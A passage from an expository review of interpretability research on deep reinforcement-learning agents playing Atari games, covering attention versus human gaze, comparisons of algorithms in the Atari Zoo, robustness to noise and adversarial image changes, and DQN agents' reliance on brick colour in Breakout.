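| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.91 | 0.82 | −0.59 | 0.68 |
| Seaquest | 0.82 | −0.12 | −0.65 | 0.84 |

The average for predicted gaze is 0.81. Guo and colleagues conclude that small changes in similarity reliably predict changes in performance. But in Breakout, Freeway and Ms. Pac-Man, similarity to a plain motion map predicted the score almost as well. The agents in those games may just have learned to attend to moving objects, which people also watch. Only Seaquest shows a strong link with gaze in both analyses and none with motion. In Frostbite, the link with gaze disappeared in the analysis of real fixations.

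Training time is an even bigger problem for their conclusion. Scores rise with training, and the average similarity had a correlation of 0.99 with training time. If score and similarity each had a correlation of 0.9 with training time and were otherwise unrelated, they would still have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the PPO agents never scored a point, yet their attention maps became more like human gaze, so similarity can rise without the score improving. In Ms. Pac-Man, similarity first fell and then rose, and it followed the score closely throughout, so the link between the two is harder to attribute to training time.

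### The discount factor

Guo and colleagues varied only one PPO setting, the discount factor $\gamma$. They trained agents with seven values from 0.1 to 0.9999, including the usual 0.99. A reward 50 steps away keeps 99.5% of its value when $\gamma$ is 0.9999, but only 0.5% when it is 0.9. On average, the maps were most like human gaze at 0.9, though the value that gave the closest match ranged from 0.5 in Seaquest to 0.99 in Montezuma's Revenge.

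The Breakout agents attended mainly to the ball when the discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.9, to the number of remaining lives when it was 0.9999, and to both when it was 0.99. In Seaquest, where a submarine must surface to refill its oxygen, agents with $\gamma$ above 0.9 attended to the oxygen bar, while the agent at 0.9 attended to an approaching enemy. The agent at 0.9 scored 15% more than the agent at 0.99 in Seaquest and 18% more in Ms. Pac-Man. In most of the games, though, the agent at 0.99 scored highest, so the agent with the most human-like attention was often not the best player.

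This is better evidence than the training curves, because the experimenters changed the discount factor themselves and attention changed as a result. But the agent may have used the lives display to predict reward without using it to choose actions. Remaining lives matter more to the critic when distant rewards get more weight, the actor usually shares the critic's layers, and the saliency formula also counts changes that don't affect the choice of action. The lower similarity to human gaze at high $\gamma$ also doesn't show that people ignore the display, since Guo and colleagues suggest that players remember such information and check it only now and then.

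### Failures and unfamiliar states

An agent may lose a life because it missed an important object, or because it attended to the object and then chose badly. To separate these cases, Guo and colleagues took 100 frames from just before the agent lost a life in each game except Freeway, where it played almost perfectly. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less like human gaze in these frames than in ordinary play. In one frame, the agent attended to the bottom of a ladder instead of the nearby enemy. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more like human gaze than usual. The Ms. Pac-Man agent attended to the ghost, as the gaze model predicted a human would, but still ran into it.

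Guo and colleagues interpret the first pattern as a failure of perception and the second as a failure of policy. The examples fit this interpretation, but another explanation is possible for Ms. Pac-Man. Just before a death, the ghost is next to Pac-Man, so everything of interest is in one place and two maps can easily match. The gaze model is also least certain in these situations, because the people it was trained on were seldom in them.

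Guo and colleagues also tested late-game frames from human play in which the scores were higher than the agents' best. Similarity fell in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, where these frames contain new objects. In one Frostbite frame, the gaze model highlighted a polar bear that the agent had never encountered. Similarity rose in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, where the late game has more and faster enemies but no new types. In Breakout, CC fell but KL hardly changed, perhaps because the agent still attended to the ball and paddle while the unfamiliar layout of bricks changed the rest of its attention map. Guo and colleagues say controlled experiments are needed to confirm these explanations.

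### Other algorithms

Guo and colleagues tested whether the link with score extended beyond PPO by analysing published agents trained with DQN, C51, Rainbow (a DQN variant that combines several improvements), A2C and two evolutionary algorithms, which improve networks by random variation and selection. Across 24 agents per game, the correlation between score and similarity was 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man, 0.74 in Freeway, 0.63 in Breakout, 0.55 in Seaquest and 0.30 in Frostbite, where it was not significant.

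The correlation is across agents that had finished training, not within one agent as it improves. The 24 agents amount to fewer than 24 independent cases, because each algorithm contributed several, and agents trained the same way tend to have similar scores and maps. The result also can't show whether value-based or policy-gradient agents attend more like people, because Guo and colleagues cut the score display out of every map before the comparison. They did so because DQN and its relatives attend to it, but this removed a known difference between the two families.

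### Looking at the same things for different reasons

Even if an agent's attention matched human gaze perfectly, the match would not show how people use what they see, and people also use much information from outside the area they are looking at. Krauss and Yairi (2026), in *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, trained networks to predict the Atari-HEAD players' actions in all 20 games and measured accuracy as the advantage over always guessing the most common action. Hiding everything more than about 6 degrees from the player's gaze cut this advantage by a median of 35% to 44%, depending on the other inputs. Leaving out the gaze position but keeping the whole picture cut it by only 2% to 3%.

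In one Space Invaders frame, the player was looking at the aliens while the cannon was under a shield. The player moved right to get clear of the shield, and the networks given the full frame predicted this. The networks given only the area around the gaze predicted a shot, which would have hit the shield. The player must have known where the cannon was, from peripheral vision or memory, but a gaze map of that frame would not mark it.

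Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well a variant of DQN plays six games when it sees only what people look at. They predicted where people had looked over the previous three seconds and masked the picture's encoded features everywhere else, hiding about 84% of them. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the same agent without a mask scores 1, the masked agents averaged 0.52, which suggests that gaze does not mark everything a player needs. Agents with masks of the same size, built from the features that best predicted human actions, scored 1.10, which was not significantly different from the score without a mask.

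The cut-off was harsh, and the researchers warn that gaze might help more as an additional input to the agent. Zhang and colleagues had done something similar with agents that learned by imitating the players. Adding predicted gaze raised scores in 19 of 20 games, by 115% on average, though about half of that average came from Breakout alone.

Agents can also produce a human-like saliency map while moving their gaze differently from people. Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Eyes*, trained an agent that sees only one small patch of the screen at a time and must choose where to look next. Its saliency, added up over the early part of a game, closely matched people's, but the order in which it looked at things did not. In one scene from Asterix, it kept looking at an empty part of the screen while its character was in the opposite corner. In Seaquest, it learned to attend to its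 submarine, as people do, but scored only 68 points, about as many as random play.

Guo and colleagues recommend using mismatches between agents' attention and human gaze to form hypotheses, then changing the game to test them. In Seaquest, an experimenter could freeze the oxygen display at full while the oxygen kept falling, and record when people and agents surface. If both stayed down until they ran out of air, that would be direct evidence that both use the display to decide when to surface, even if the people rarely looked at it.

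## Seven algorithms trained with the same network on Atari

Researchers need agents that otherwise differ as little as possible to test whether the learning algorithm affects which features a network learns. In 2018, Petroski Such and colleagues released the Atari Zoo, a collection of trained agents meant for this kind of comparison. It covers seven algorithms on 55 games, with at least three runs per game, each starting from different random weights. The collection does not include PPO or QR-DQN, and its creators described their analyses as initial.

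### What the agents share

All seven algorithms use the three convolutional layers of DeepMind's 2015 network, followed by fully connected units. The networks differ at the output end.

| Algorithm | Family | Output | Origin of the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | policy-gradient | action probabilities and $V$ | trained for the Zoo |
| IMPALA | policy-gradient | action probabilities and $V$ | trained for the Zoo |
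| DQN | value-based | one Q-value per action | imported |
| Rainbow | value-based | a distribution of returns per action | imported |
| Ape-X | value-based | Q-values from two separate streams | trained for the Zoo |
| ES | evolutionary | one number per action | trained for the Zoo |
| Deep GA | evolutionary | one number per action | trained for the Zoo |

IMPALA collects play from many copies of the game, 25 in this case. Ape-X uses 384 copies and a replay buffer of about two million steps. Its network has two streams, one that estimates the value of the state and another that estimates the advantage of each action. The evolutionary methods don't compute gradients. ES (evolution strategies) tests thousands of randomly altered copies of a network and shifts the weights towards the alterations that scored well. Deep GA (a genetic algorithm) keeps the best 20 of 1,000 networks and randomly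 alters them to make the next generation.

The DQN and Rainbow agents came from Dopamine, a software package that had released only fully trained agents. For the other five algorithms, the Zoo also has versions saved at several points in training, including the point, if any, where an agent reached a human-level score. A researcher can therefore compare A2C with Ape-X at similar scores, but not with DQN. All seven algorithms use nearly the same network, but their training differs in learning rate, number of game copies and amount of play.

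### First-layer filters

A first-layer filter has an 8×8 grid of weights for each of the four stacked frames, or 256 weights. These weights apply directly to pixels, so researchers can display them as small pictures. In networks trained on photographs, many filters look like edge detectors, with a bright stripe next to a dark one.

Petroski Such and colleagues sometimes found similar filters in the agents trained with gradients, though never as crisp, perhaps because Atari screens are simple. The filters of the evolutionary agents looked less regular, even in games where they scored about as well as the gradient-trained agents. The filters of DQN and A2C also looked more random in Venture, where both often fail to learn. The structure therefore seems to come from successful training with gradients, whether the algorithm is value-based or policy-gradient.

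The researchers searched for the image patches that most strongly activated individual filters. One filter in a Rainbow agent for Seaquest always responded most strongly at the same place on the screen, so later layers may use it as a fixed reference point. Another responded to blinking objects. The oxygen meter blinks when it is low, and the submarine can blink before its oxygen runs out. This filter could therefore help the agent notice that it must surface, although nobody tested this.

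They also generated artificial inputs by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels to make a chosen unit as active as possible. For Pong, units in the third layer of DQN and Rainbow gave similar pictures, with vertical lines and small ball-like objects. At the output layer in Seaquest, Rainbow's picture contained what looked like a submarine and the seabed, while DQN's contained nothing recognizable. However, Rainbow's output stands for the probability of a low return and DQN's for a Q-value, so the pictures may differ more because of what the outputs represent than because of the features in earlier layers.

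The algorithms differed most clearly in how they weighted the four input frames. Petroski Such and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the weights on each frame and divided by the average for the newest frame. In DQN, Rainbow, Ape-X and A2C, older frames had smaller weights than the newest. The evolutionary methods showed no preference among the frames. A penalty on large weights can't be the whole explanation, because ES, an evolutionary method, had such a penalty too. The researchers suggest that current observations have more influence on the gradients.

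A network can use information from an older frame even if it gives that frame a smaller weight. Suppose a filter multiplies a pixel by 1.0 in the newest frame and by −0.5 in the previous one. An object with a brightness of 0.8 contributes 0.4 to the filter's output if it stays on that pixel, 0.8 if it has just arrived and −0.4 if it has just left, so the output differs in all three cases.

Even so, the measure seems to reflect real use of past frames. Petroski Such and colleagues ranked the games by how much weight DQN's filters gave to the past. They compared this ranking with an earlier study by Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin, which had used information theory to identify eight games where DQN uses past frames. Six of the eight were among the top twelve in the new ranking, compared with about two expected by chance.

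### Different algorithms see different parts of a game

Petroski Such and colleagues also tested whether the frames from an agent's play reveal which algorithm trained it. For each of 13 games, they trained an image classifier to name the algorithm from a single gray frame. They measured its success with the F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For a given algorithm, precision $P$ is the share of frames attributed to it that came from it, and recall $R$ is the share of its frames that the classifier found. If DQN produced 120 frames and the classifier attributes 100 frames to DQN, 90 of them correctly, then $P$ is 0.90, $R$ is 0.75 and F1 is 0.82. Guessing at random among seven equally common algorithms would give an F1 of about 0.14.

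The average F1 ranged from 0.73 in Atlantis to 0.96 in five games, including Amidar and Venture. No algorithm scored below 0.5 in any game. These scores may be too high, because the researchers tested on 20% of the frames, and neighbouring frames look almost the same. If the test frames came from the same episodes as the training frames, the classifier could do well by recognizing particular episodes. It may also have used the score display, which would help it identify the strongest agents.

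In Seaquest, where the average was 0.88, the classifier often confused A2C, ES and Deep GA with one another because their agents played alike. Videos showed that in all three runs of each algorithm, the agent dived to the bottom, shot fish and stayed there until its oxygen ran out. The value-based agents played with more sophisticated strategies. Ape-X, for example, learned a series of moves for surfacing and refilling its oxygen.

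Petroski Such and colleagues found the same pattern in the console's memory. They arranged the memory states from all the agents' games using t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a flat map. The states that A2C and ES visited overlapped, while those that Ape-X visited lay in a separate region. They also mapped each agent's hidden-layer activity. A2C's map had a cluster of frames in which the oxygen was running out, and Ape-X's had a cluster in which the submarine was surfacing for more oxygen.

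This makes it hard to compare the two networks' features. If a researcher found a unit that responds when the submarine refills at the surface in the Ape-X network but not in the A2C network, the loss function could be responsible. The difference could also arise because the A2C agent doesn't refill, so its network had little opportunity to learn what refilling looks like. If A2C had happened to discover surfacing early in training, it might have developed the same unit.

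Showing both networks the same frames makes the measurement fair, but they were still trained on different gameplay. Removing that difference would require training both algorithms on the same gameplay, which is easy for an off-policy method like DQN but awkward for an on-policy one like A2C.

How the algorithms group also depends on what is measured. A2C resembles DQN and Ape-X in its first-layer filters, but the evolutionary methods in the states it visits in Seaquest. Petroski Such and colleagues name A2C but not IMPALA among the agents that got stuck in that game, so the Seaquest result doesn't show that policy-gradient methods in general have this problem.

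### Random noise

Petroski Such and colleagues next added increasing amounts of random noise to the agents' observations and recorded how far the scores fell. They reported that, "with some caveats", methods that represent the policy directly appeared more robust. These methods were A2C, IMPALA and the two evolutionary methods, so the result is not specific to policy gradients.

The main caveat is how they measured the loss. One of their plots shows each agent's score under noise as a share of its score without noise, counting random play as zero. Suppose a value-based agent falls from 10,000 points to 4,000 and a direct-policy agent falls from 1,000 to 800. The second looks more robust because it keeps 80% of its score while the first keeps 40%, but the first still scores five times as much. The value-based methods in the Zoo did have higher scores overall, and Petroski Such and colleagues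 acknowledged that this confounds the comparison.

In Seaquest, an agent could appear robust to noise because it plays poorly. An agent that sits at the bottom and shoots probably needs less information from the picture than one that has to watch its oxygen and surface in time. Noise can then hurt the weaker agent less, even if its network is no better at processing noisy images.

The researchers planned to repeat the test with agents saved when they reached human-level scores. DQN and Rainbow had no such saved agents, so Ape-X would have been the only value-based method in that comparison. The original test covered only 13 games, and the researchers left three of them out of the plot of relative scores because at least one algorithm did worse than random play on them even without noise. The result is a reasonable basis for a hypothesis about the two families, but I don't expect it to settle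 anything about them.

The researchers also added noise to the weights of the convolutional layers. A2C and IMPALA held up somewhat better than the rest relative to their own scores, though the researchers saw "no incontrovertible trend". They had expected the evolutionary methods to do best, because those methods train by altering weights at random. This test measures how sensitive a network is to small changes in its weights, and a network that tolerates them can still rely on a very fragile cue in the image.

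### Adversarial changes to the image

Random noise mostly cancels itself out. An adversarial change is a small alteration designed to mislead a particular network, so its effects add up. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tested such changes on agents trained with DQN, A3C and TRPO, a policy-gradient method that, like PPO after it, limits how far each update can move the policy. They calculated the change $\eta$ with the fast gradient sign method:

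$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the network's weighting of the actions, and $J$ is a loss that increases as the network puts less weight on the action it originally weighted most. Each pixel's value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss.

Tiny changes to many inputs can add up. For a linear output with 28,224 inputs and weights of size 0.01, changing every input by 0.001 in the worst direction shifts the output by 28,224 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.28. If the directions are random, the typical shift is 168 times smaller, about 0.0017. An agent can therefore be robust to random noise and still fail under an adversarial change of the same size.

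Huang and colleagues used four games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. All the agents had the smaller network from 2013. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents and kept up to three whose scores were within 80% of the best. Some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, had only one agent left.

In many cases, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. That changes each pixel by about a quarter of one gray level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the altered picture in that format would erase the change. All three algorithms were vulnerable, but DQN was the most vulnerable, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Huang and colleagues showed the difference only as curves and gave no figure for it.

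In another version of the attack, Huang and colleagues concentrated the whole budget on the most influential pixels. With $\epsilon$ at 0.001, this is enough to turn about 28 inputs from black to white. In one Pong frame, the most effective change was to draw a fake ball below the real one. These concentrated attacks did the most damage, and they worked nearly as well when designed for an agent trained with a different algorithm. Attacks spread thinly over the whole image also transferred between algorithms, but lost more of their effect. The transfer suggests that the networks shared some sensitivities. For example, a fake ball would plausibly fool any agent that follows the ball.

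### Did the ranking hold up?

Several later studies also found DQN more fragile, but for reasons that may have little to do with its loss. Lin, Hong and colleagues compared DQN and A3C on five Atari games in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017). They altered the image only when the agent strongly preferred one action over another, and attacking a quarter of the frames did as much damage as attacking all of them. DQN was more vulnerable in most of the games, but not in Pong, one of the three where Huang and colleagues had found it clearly weaker. Lin and colleagues suggested that stronger agents may be more robust, but in the Atari Zoo the higher-scoring agents had seemed less robust to random noise.

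A 2018 survey, Behzadan and Munir's *The Faults in Our Pi Stars*, repeated the ranking, relying on these two studies. The largest differences appear in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), which proposed a way to train more robust agents and used ordinary DQN and A3C agents as baselines. The attack refined its change to the image over ten gradient steps. The columns give the largest change allowed to any pixel, where 1/255 is one gray level.

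| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,325.5 | 29.5 | 0 | 0 |
| BankHeist | A3C | 1,109.0 | 1,102.5 | 534.5 | 115.0 |
| Pong | DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 |
| Pong | A3C | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −17.9 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | A3C | 34,420 | 31,040 | 3,025 | 350 |

When the input changes by one gray level (1/255), DQN loses all or nearly all of its score, while A3C loses almost none. Their starting scores in Pong are identical, so a difference in skill can't explain the gap there. The paper gives two likely causes. The A3C network had max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and so discard many small changes, and A3C's training was more random. The paper also reports a pessimistic score, which assumes that at every step the agent takes the worst action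 that a change of 1/255 might cause. Both algorithms scored at or near the minimum on this measure in all three games. The method overestimates what an attacker can do, so these low scores don't prove that A3C would fail, but its apparent robustness isn't guaranteed.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) tested DQN and A2C against an attacker that used reinforcement learning to learn which actions to push the agent towards. The experiments allowed the attacker larger changes against A2C than against DQN in all five games played by both.

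Despite the larger changes, A2C kept more of its score in four of the five games. In Pong, for example, DQN fell from 21 to −21 and A2C from 20 to −13, although A2C's limit was two and a half times as high. The exception was Seaquest, where A2C fell from 1,752 to 4 with a limit ten times as high as DQN's. DQN started from 10,650 in that game, so A2C was again a much weaker player. Random noise within the same limits left A2C's scores almost unchanged and clearly lowered DQN's average only in Seaquest.

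The ranking also appears in a test that does not depend on how the network processes its input. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, used CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole and receives four numbers instead of an image. They assumed the attacker could always force the action it wanted, and counted how many forced actions it needed to ruin an episode. The averages were close, at 7.1 for DQN, 7.5 for PPO and 7.7 for A2C. With five forced actions, DQN lost about 463 of a possible 500 points, PPO 268 and A2C 224. These differences reflect how well each policy recovers from mistakes, and differences in recovery may also explain part of the gap on Atari.

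Robustness also varied substantially between tasks in *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), which tested DQN, PPO and a third algorithm on a lunar lander and a driving task, again with short lists of numbers as input.

DQN's greater fragility to adversarial changes has held up fairly well on Atari, but no study here has isolated the value-based loss as its cause. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that robustness to one tested change doesn't ensure robustness to another, so the ranking may not hold for other kinds of change. Changes spread over the whole screen also can't show which object an agent depends on, so later experimenters recoloured single objects, such as the bricks in Breakout, or altered the rules of the game.

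## Breakout: attention to the bricks under four algorithms

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points. An agent needs the positions of the ball and paddle to keep the ball in play. The bricks are less useful for choosing the next move than for estimating how many points are left to win. Beylier and colleagues found that agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN came to depend heavily on how the bricks look, while agents trained with A2C and PPO did not.

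They trained ten agents with each algorithm on each of four games (Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man), 160 agents in all. Every network had the same three convolutional layers and a last hidden layer of 512 units, so the architectures differed only at the output. Other parts of the paper concern a simulated human arm and a version of Pong with two balls.

### The hierarchical-attention profile

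To compare this many agents, the researchers needed a number for each object instead of a picture for each frame. They listed the objects in advance, which for Breakout were the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score display. They then collected 50 frames in which all these objects were visible and none overlapped, and labelled the pixels of each object.

For each frame $x$, they apply LRP twice. The first pass divides the network's output among the units of the last hidden layer, which gives unit $k$ a relevance of $R_k(x)$. They keep the smallest set of units, $S$, that holds at least 90% of the total. The second pass starts from one of these units with a relevance of 1 and divides it among the pixels. The pixels of object $o_j$ together receive $R_j^{(k)}(x)$. The hierarchical-attention profile, or h-profile, multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products over the units and averages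 over the set of frames $X$:

$$h(o_j)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{k\in S}R_k(x)\,R_j^{(k)}(x)$$

Here is an example with invented numbers, one frame and two hidden units. Unit A has an activity of 2 and an output weight of 0.3, so it contributes 0.6 to the output. Unit B has an activity of 1 and a weight of 0.4, so it contributes 0.4. The LRP rule for this layer divides relevance in proportion to positive contributions, so the relevances are also 0.6 and 0.4. Unit A alone falls short of 90%, so $S$ contains both units. Suppose the second pass gives these results:

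| Unit | Relevance of the unit | Passed to the ball | Passed to the bricks | Passed to the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The ball gets $h=0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.1=0.46$, and the bricks get $0.6\times0.1+0.4\times0.8=0.38$. Together they get 0.84, so the ball's share is 55% and the bricks' share is 45%. The percentages in this study are likewise shares of the total for the listed objects only.

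The profile adds up relevance without correcting for size, and the wall of bricks is much larger than the ball. An earlier measure, from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, does correct for it by comparing an object's relevance per pixel with the average for the whole frame:

$$r=\frac{R_o/n_o}{R_f/n_f}$$

Here $R_o$ is the relevance on the object's $n_o$ pixels, and $R_f$ is the relevance on all $n_f$ pixels of the frame.

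Suppose the bricks cover 1,000 of the 7,056 pixels in a frame and receive 60% of the relevance, while the ball and its immediate surroundings cover 50 pixels and receive 5%. Then $r$ is 4.2 for the bricks and 7.1 for the ball. On average, a pixel in the ball's region receives more relevance than a brick pixel, even though the bricks receive twelve times as much in total. So an h-profile with 60% on the bricks doesn't mean that the network relies more on a brick than on the ball. When two agents see the same frames, though, the areas are the same for both, so the size of the wall can't explain a difference between their profiles.

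Beylier and colleagues used the same frames, taken from A2C agents' play, for every algorithm and stage of training. This keeps the measurement consistent, but it means the DQN agents were measured on situations that a different kind of agent had produced. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement with frames generated afresh at each evaluation, and DQN and QR-DQN still ended up with most of their attention on the bricks. Varying the number of frames from 5 to 200 shifted the values, but the overall pattern already appeared with few frames.

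### From the ball and paddle to the bricks

Early in training on Breakout, the agents' attention changed in much the same way under all four algorithms. Attention to the bricks and the score display fell quickly, and attention to the ball and the paddle rose, before the agents' scores noticeably improved.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* reports a similar sequence for DQN agents, with different software and the area-corrected measure. The researchers trained six networks for 200 epochs of 100,000 updates each and saved a copy after every epoch. They computed maps for every copy on the same frames, recorded from a fully trained agent. Relevance rose first on the ball and a few epochs later on the paddle. The networks reliably singled out the ball before they could play even moderately well. The researchers take this as a sign that the convolutional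 filters had adapted to moving objects while the upper layers couldn't yet turn that information into good moves.

They suggest that the network learns to attend to the ball first because the ball's position and direction directly predict a change in score. The paddle affects the score only later, by keeping the ball in play, and a network needs more training to connect an action with a delayed reward.

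The DQN and QR-DQN agents then shifted their attention back to the bricks until it reached about 60%, while the A2C and PPO agents' attention to the bricks stayed at about 20%. The DQN agents' attention to the bricks began to rise early, when their score levelled off at around 200 points. Agents trained with the other three algorithms reached around 400 points.

DQN's low score makes it hard to compare with A2C or PPO, since being weaker may itself change what an agent attends to. QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO but still put three times as much attention on the bricks, so score doesn't explain the difference in attention.

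The bricks could be useful to an agent that plans a tunnel through the wall. In the six earlier DQN runs, relevance on the tunnel (the cleared pixels in the leftmost and rightmost columns of the wall) began to grow after about 40 epochs and levelled off around epoch 80. Within a game, relevance was at first almost entirely on the ball. Once the ball had sped up, some of the relevance moved to the column where the agent was digging. After the breakthrough, a patch of relevance stayed above the wall even while the ball was below it.

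The tunnel and the bricks are different objects, however, since the tunnel consists of places where the bricks are gone. The result also depends on the mapping method. Gradient maps of the same six networks did not highlight the tunnel at all, and they highlighted the area around the ball more than the ball itself. Those maps alone would not have revealed the change that the relevance maps showed.

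### Recolouring the bricks

To find out whether the agents relied on the bricks, Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour and let the agents play. They measured the relative change in score:

$$\Delta r=\frac{r_{\text{perturbed}}-r_{\text{unaltered}}}{r_{\text{unaltered}}}$$

Each $r$ is an average over ten episodes. An agent that drops from 400 points to 20 has the same $\Delta r$ as one that drops from 200 to 10, −0.95, so the measure allows a comparison between DQN and the stronger agents. The researchers ran the test on all ten agents of each algorithm after every million training steps.

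For DQN and QR-DQN, $\Delta r$ approached −1 during training, meaning the agents scored almost nothing. It stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changed about as many pixels as they had changed with the bricks. This had no measurable effect on any of the four algorithms, so the value-based agents did not collapse simply because a large part of the picture changed.

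Preprocessing reduced the new colour to a change in brightness. The bricks stayed in place and still disappeared when hit. The test therefore shows that the value-based agents depended on the bricks' brightness. It doesn't show whether moving or hiding the bricks would have made A2C and PPO play worse, and they may still have used the bricks' positions.

If an agent used the bricks only to aim, recolouring them should spoil its aim but still let it return the ball and score points. A score near zero means that the agent also failed at returning the ball.

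One possible reason is that a Q-value includes the value of the whole situation, which depends on the remaining bricks, and the differences between actions are small in comparison. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* measures these differences by subtracting the lowest Q-value in a frame from the highest and dividing the result by the highest. In a fully trained Breakout agent, this relative gap was close to zero except when the ball had fallen to a height where the agent had to act.

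Suppose the Q-values for left, stay and right are 5.00, 4.95 and 4.90, so that the relative gap is 0.02. Suppose also that recolouring the bricks disturbs the estimate of the situation's value and lowers the three Q-values by 1.20, 1.05 and 1.20. They are now 3.80, 3.90 and 3.70, so the agent stays put instead of moving left. The errors are nearly equal, but the 0.15 difference between the errors for left and stay is larger than the original 0.05 gap between those actions. There is less reason for a policy's outputs to share a large common amount, because only the differences between them matter. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a researcher could do so by recording the Q-values for the same frames before and after recolouring.

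The explanation also raises doubt about whether the profiles can be compared across algorithms. Beylier and colleagues start LRP from the output of the network that represents the agent's policy. For DQN, that output includes the value of the state, which A2C and PPO estimate with a separate output. Greydanus and colleagues saw the critic of their A3C agent focus on the tunnel area and the actor on the ball and paddle, so the shared layers of A2C and PPO may also contain information about the bricks that the actor's output hardly uses. The gap between 60% and 20% would then partly reflect the difference between predicting value and choosing an action, and less of the gap would be due to the features the networks had learned.

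In Video Pinball, another game analysed in the earlier paper, DQN's relevance also fell on sources of points. The agent never used the flippers, the levers that keep the ball from falling out at the bottom. Instead, it nudged the table gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty. It first steered the ball through a switch on the right four times, which earned an extra ball, and then moved it to a switch on the left, where it scored indefinitely. The maps highlighted the ball, the switches and the icons that count the passes, but not the flippers. There was no policy-gradient agent to compare it with, so the example doesn't show that this pattern is peculiar to value-based methods.

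### The differences in all four games

For the other three games there is no perturbation test, only a comparison of profiles. Beylier and colleagues took the final profiles of all 40 agents in a game and computed the Euclidean distance between every two of them, which gives 780 distances. They then used a test called ANOSIM (analysis of similarities), which ranks the distances from smallest to largest and compares two averages:

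$$R=\frac{\bar r_B-\bar r_W}{M/2}$$

Here $\bar r_W$ is the average rank of pairs trained with the same algorithm, $\bar r_B$ the average rank of pairs trained with different algorithms, and $M$ the number of pairs. $R$ is 1 if every pair with the same algorithm is closer together than every pair with different algorithms, and about 0 if the algorithm makes no difference.

| Game | $R$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
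| Pong | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Breakout | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Space Invaders | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.93 | 0.01 |

The $p$-values are all 0.01 because that is the lowest value the test could give. The researchers shuffled the algorithm labels 99 times and counted how often a shuffled version gave an $R$ at least as large as the real one. The real labelling also counts as one case, so the smallest possible result is 1/100. The paper's plots mark the differences as $p<0.01$, which 99 shuffles can't establish. With separation this strong, more shuffles would very probably have given a smaller value, and $R$ is more useful here.

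These values of $R$ also rule out a simple division into two families, A2C with PPO and DQN with QR-DQN. If the two algorithms in each family had interchangeable profiles and the families were completely separate, the 380 pairs within a family would have an average rank of 190.5, whether or not the two agents shared an algorithm. The other 400 of the 780 pairs would have an average rank of 580.5. The 600 pairs with different algorithms consist of 200 from within a family and 400 from across, so their average rank would be 450.5, and $R$ would be (450.5 − 190.5)/390, or about 0.67. $R$ is higher than that in all four games, so in each game at least one family contained two algorithms whose profiles differed systematically.

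$R$ doesn't measure how big the differences are or whether they affect play. If ten agents all put 20% of their attention on the bricks and ten others all put 22%, the groups would separate perfectly but behave much alike. Breakout is the only one of the four Atari games in which the researchers showed that a difference in attention was associated with a difference in behaviour.

They repeated the analysis with three other kinds of saliency map: plain gradients, perturbation, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of an image. For each kind, they trained five agents per algorithm and game. Profiles still differed by algorithm in Breakout and Space Invaders. DQN and QR-DQN agents favoured the bricks under every method, though the percentages varied. In A2C and PPO agents, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight than the other methods did, perhaps because its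 noise spreads saliency from the ball and the score display into the bricks between them.

Four methods agree on the bricks, so LRP is unlikely to have produced the effect. The methods could still share a bias towards large objects. In the researchers' own version of Pong, a ball twice the normal size drew substantially more attention in untrained networks.

### PPO and A2C side by side

The statistics do not show whether PPO and A2C are among the algorithms that differ. In *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021) directly compared the features the two algorithms use and found "no remarkable difference".

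The method trains a second network to produce a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel of the four stacked frames. The original agent, which stays fixed, receives the frames multiplied by the mask. Training penalizes changes in the agent's actions and value estimates, summed over stretches of 64 steps, and rewards the mask for blanking out as much of the picture as it can. What remains should be roughly the smallest part of the picture the agent needs to behave as before. In tests, PPO agents scored on average at least as well with the masked picture as with the full one.

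The comparison between algorithms, though, is only visual. Shi and colleagues show masks for one PPO agent and one A2C agent, describe PPO's features as somewhat more salient and complete, and suggest that this partly explains why PPO usually plays better. One agent per algorithm is too few to support that, since two PPO agents trained with different random seeds might differ as much.

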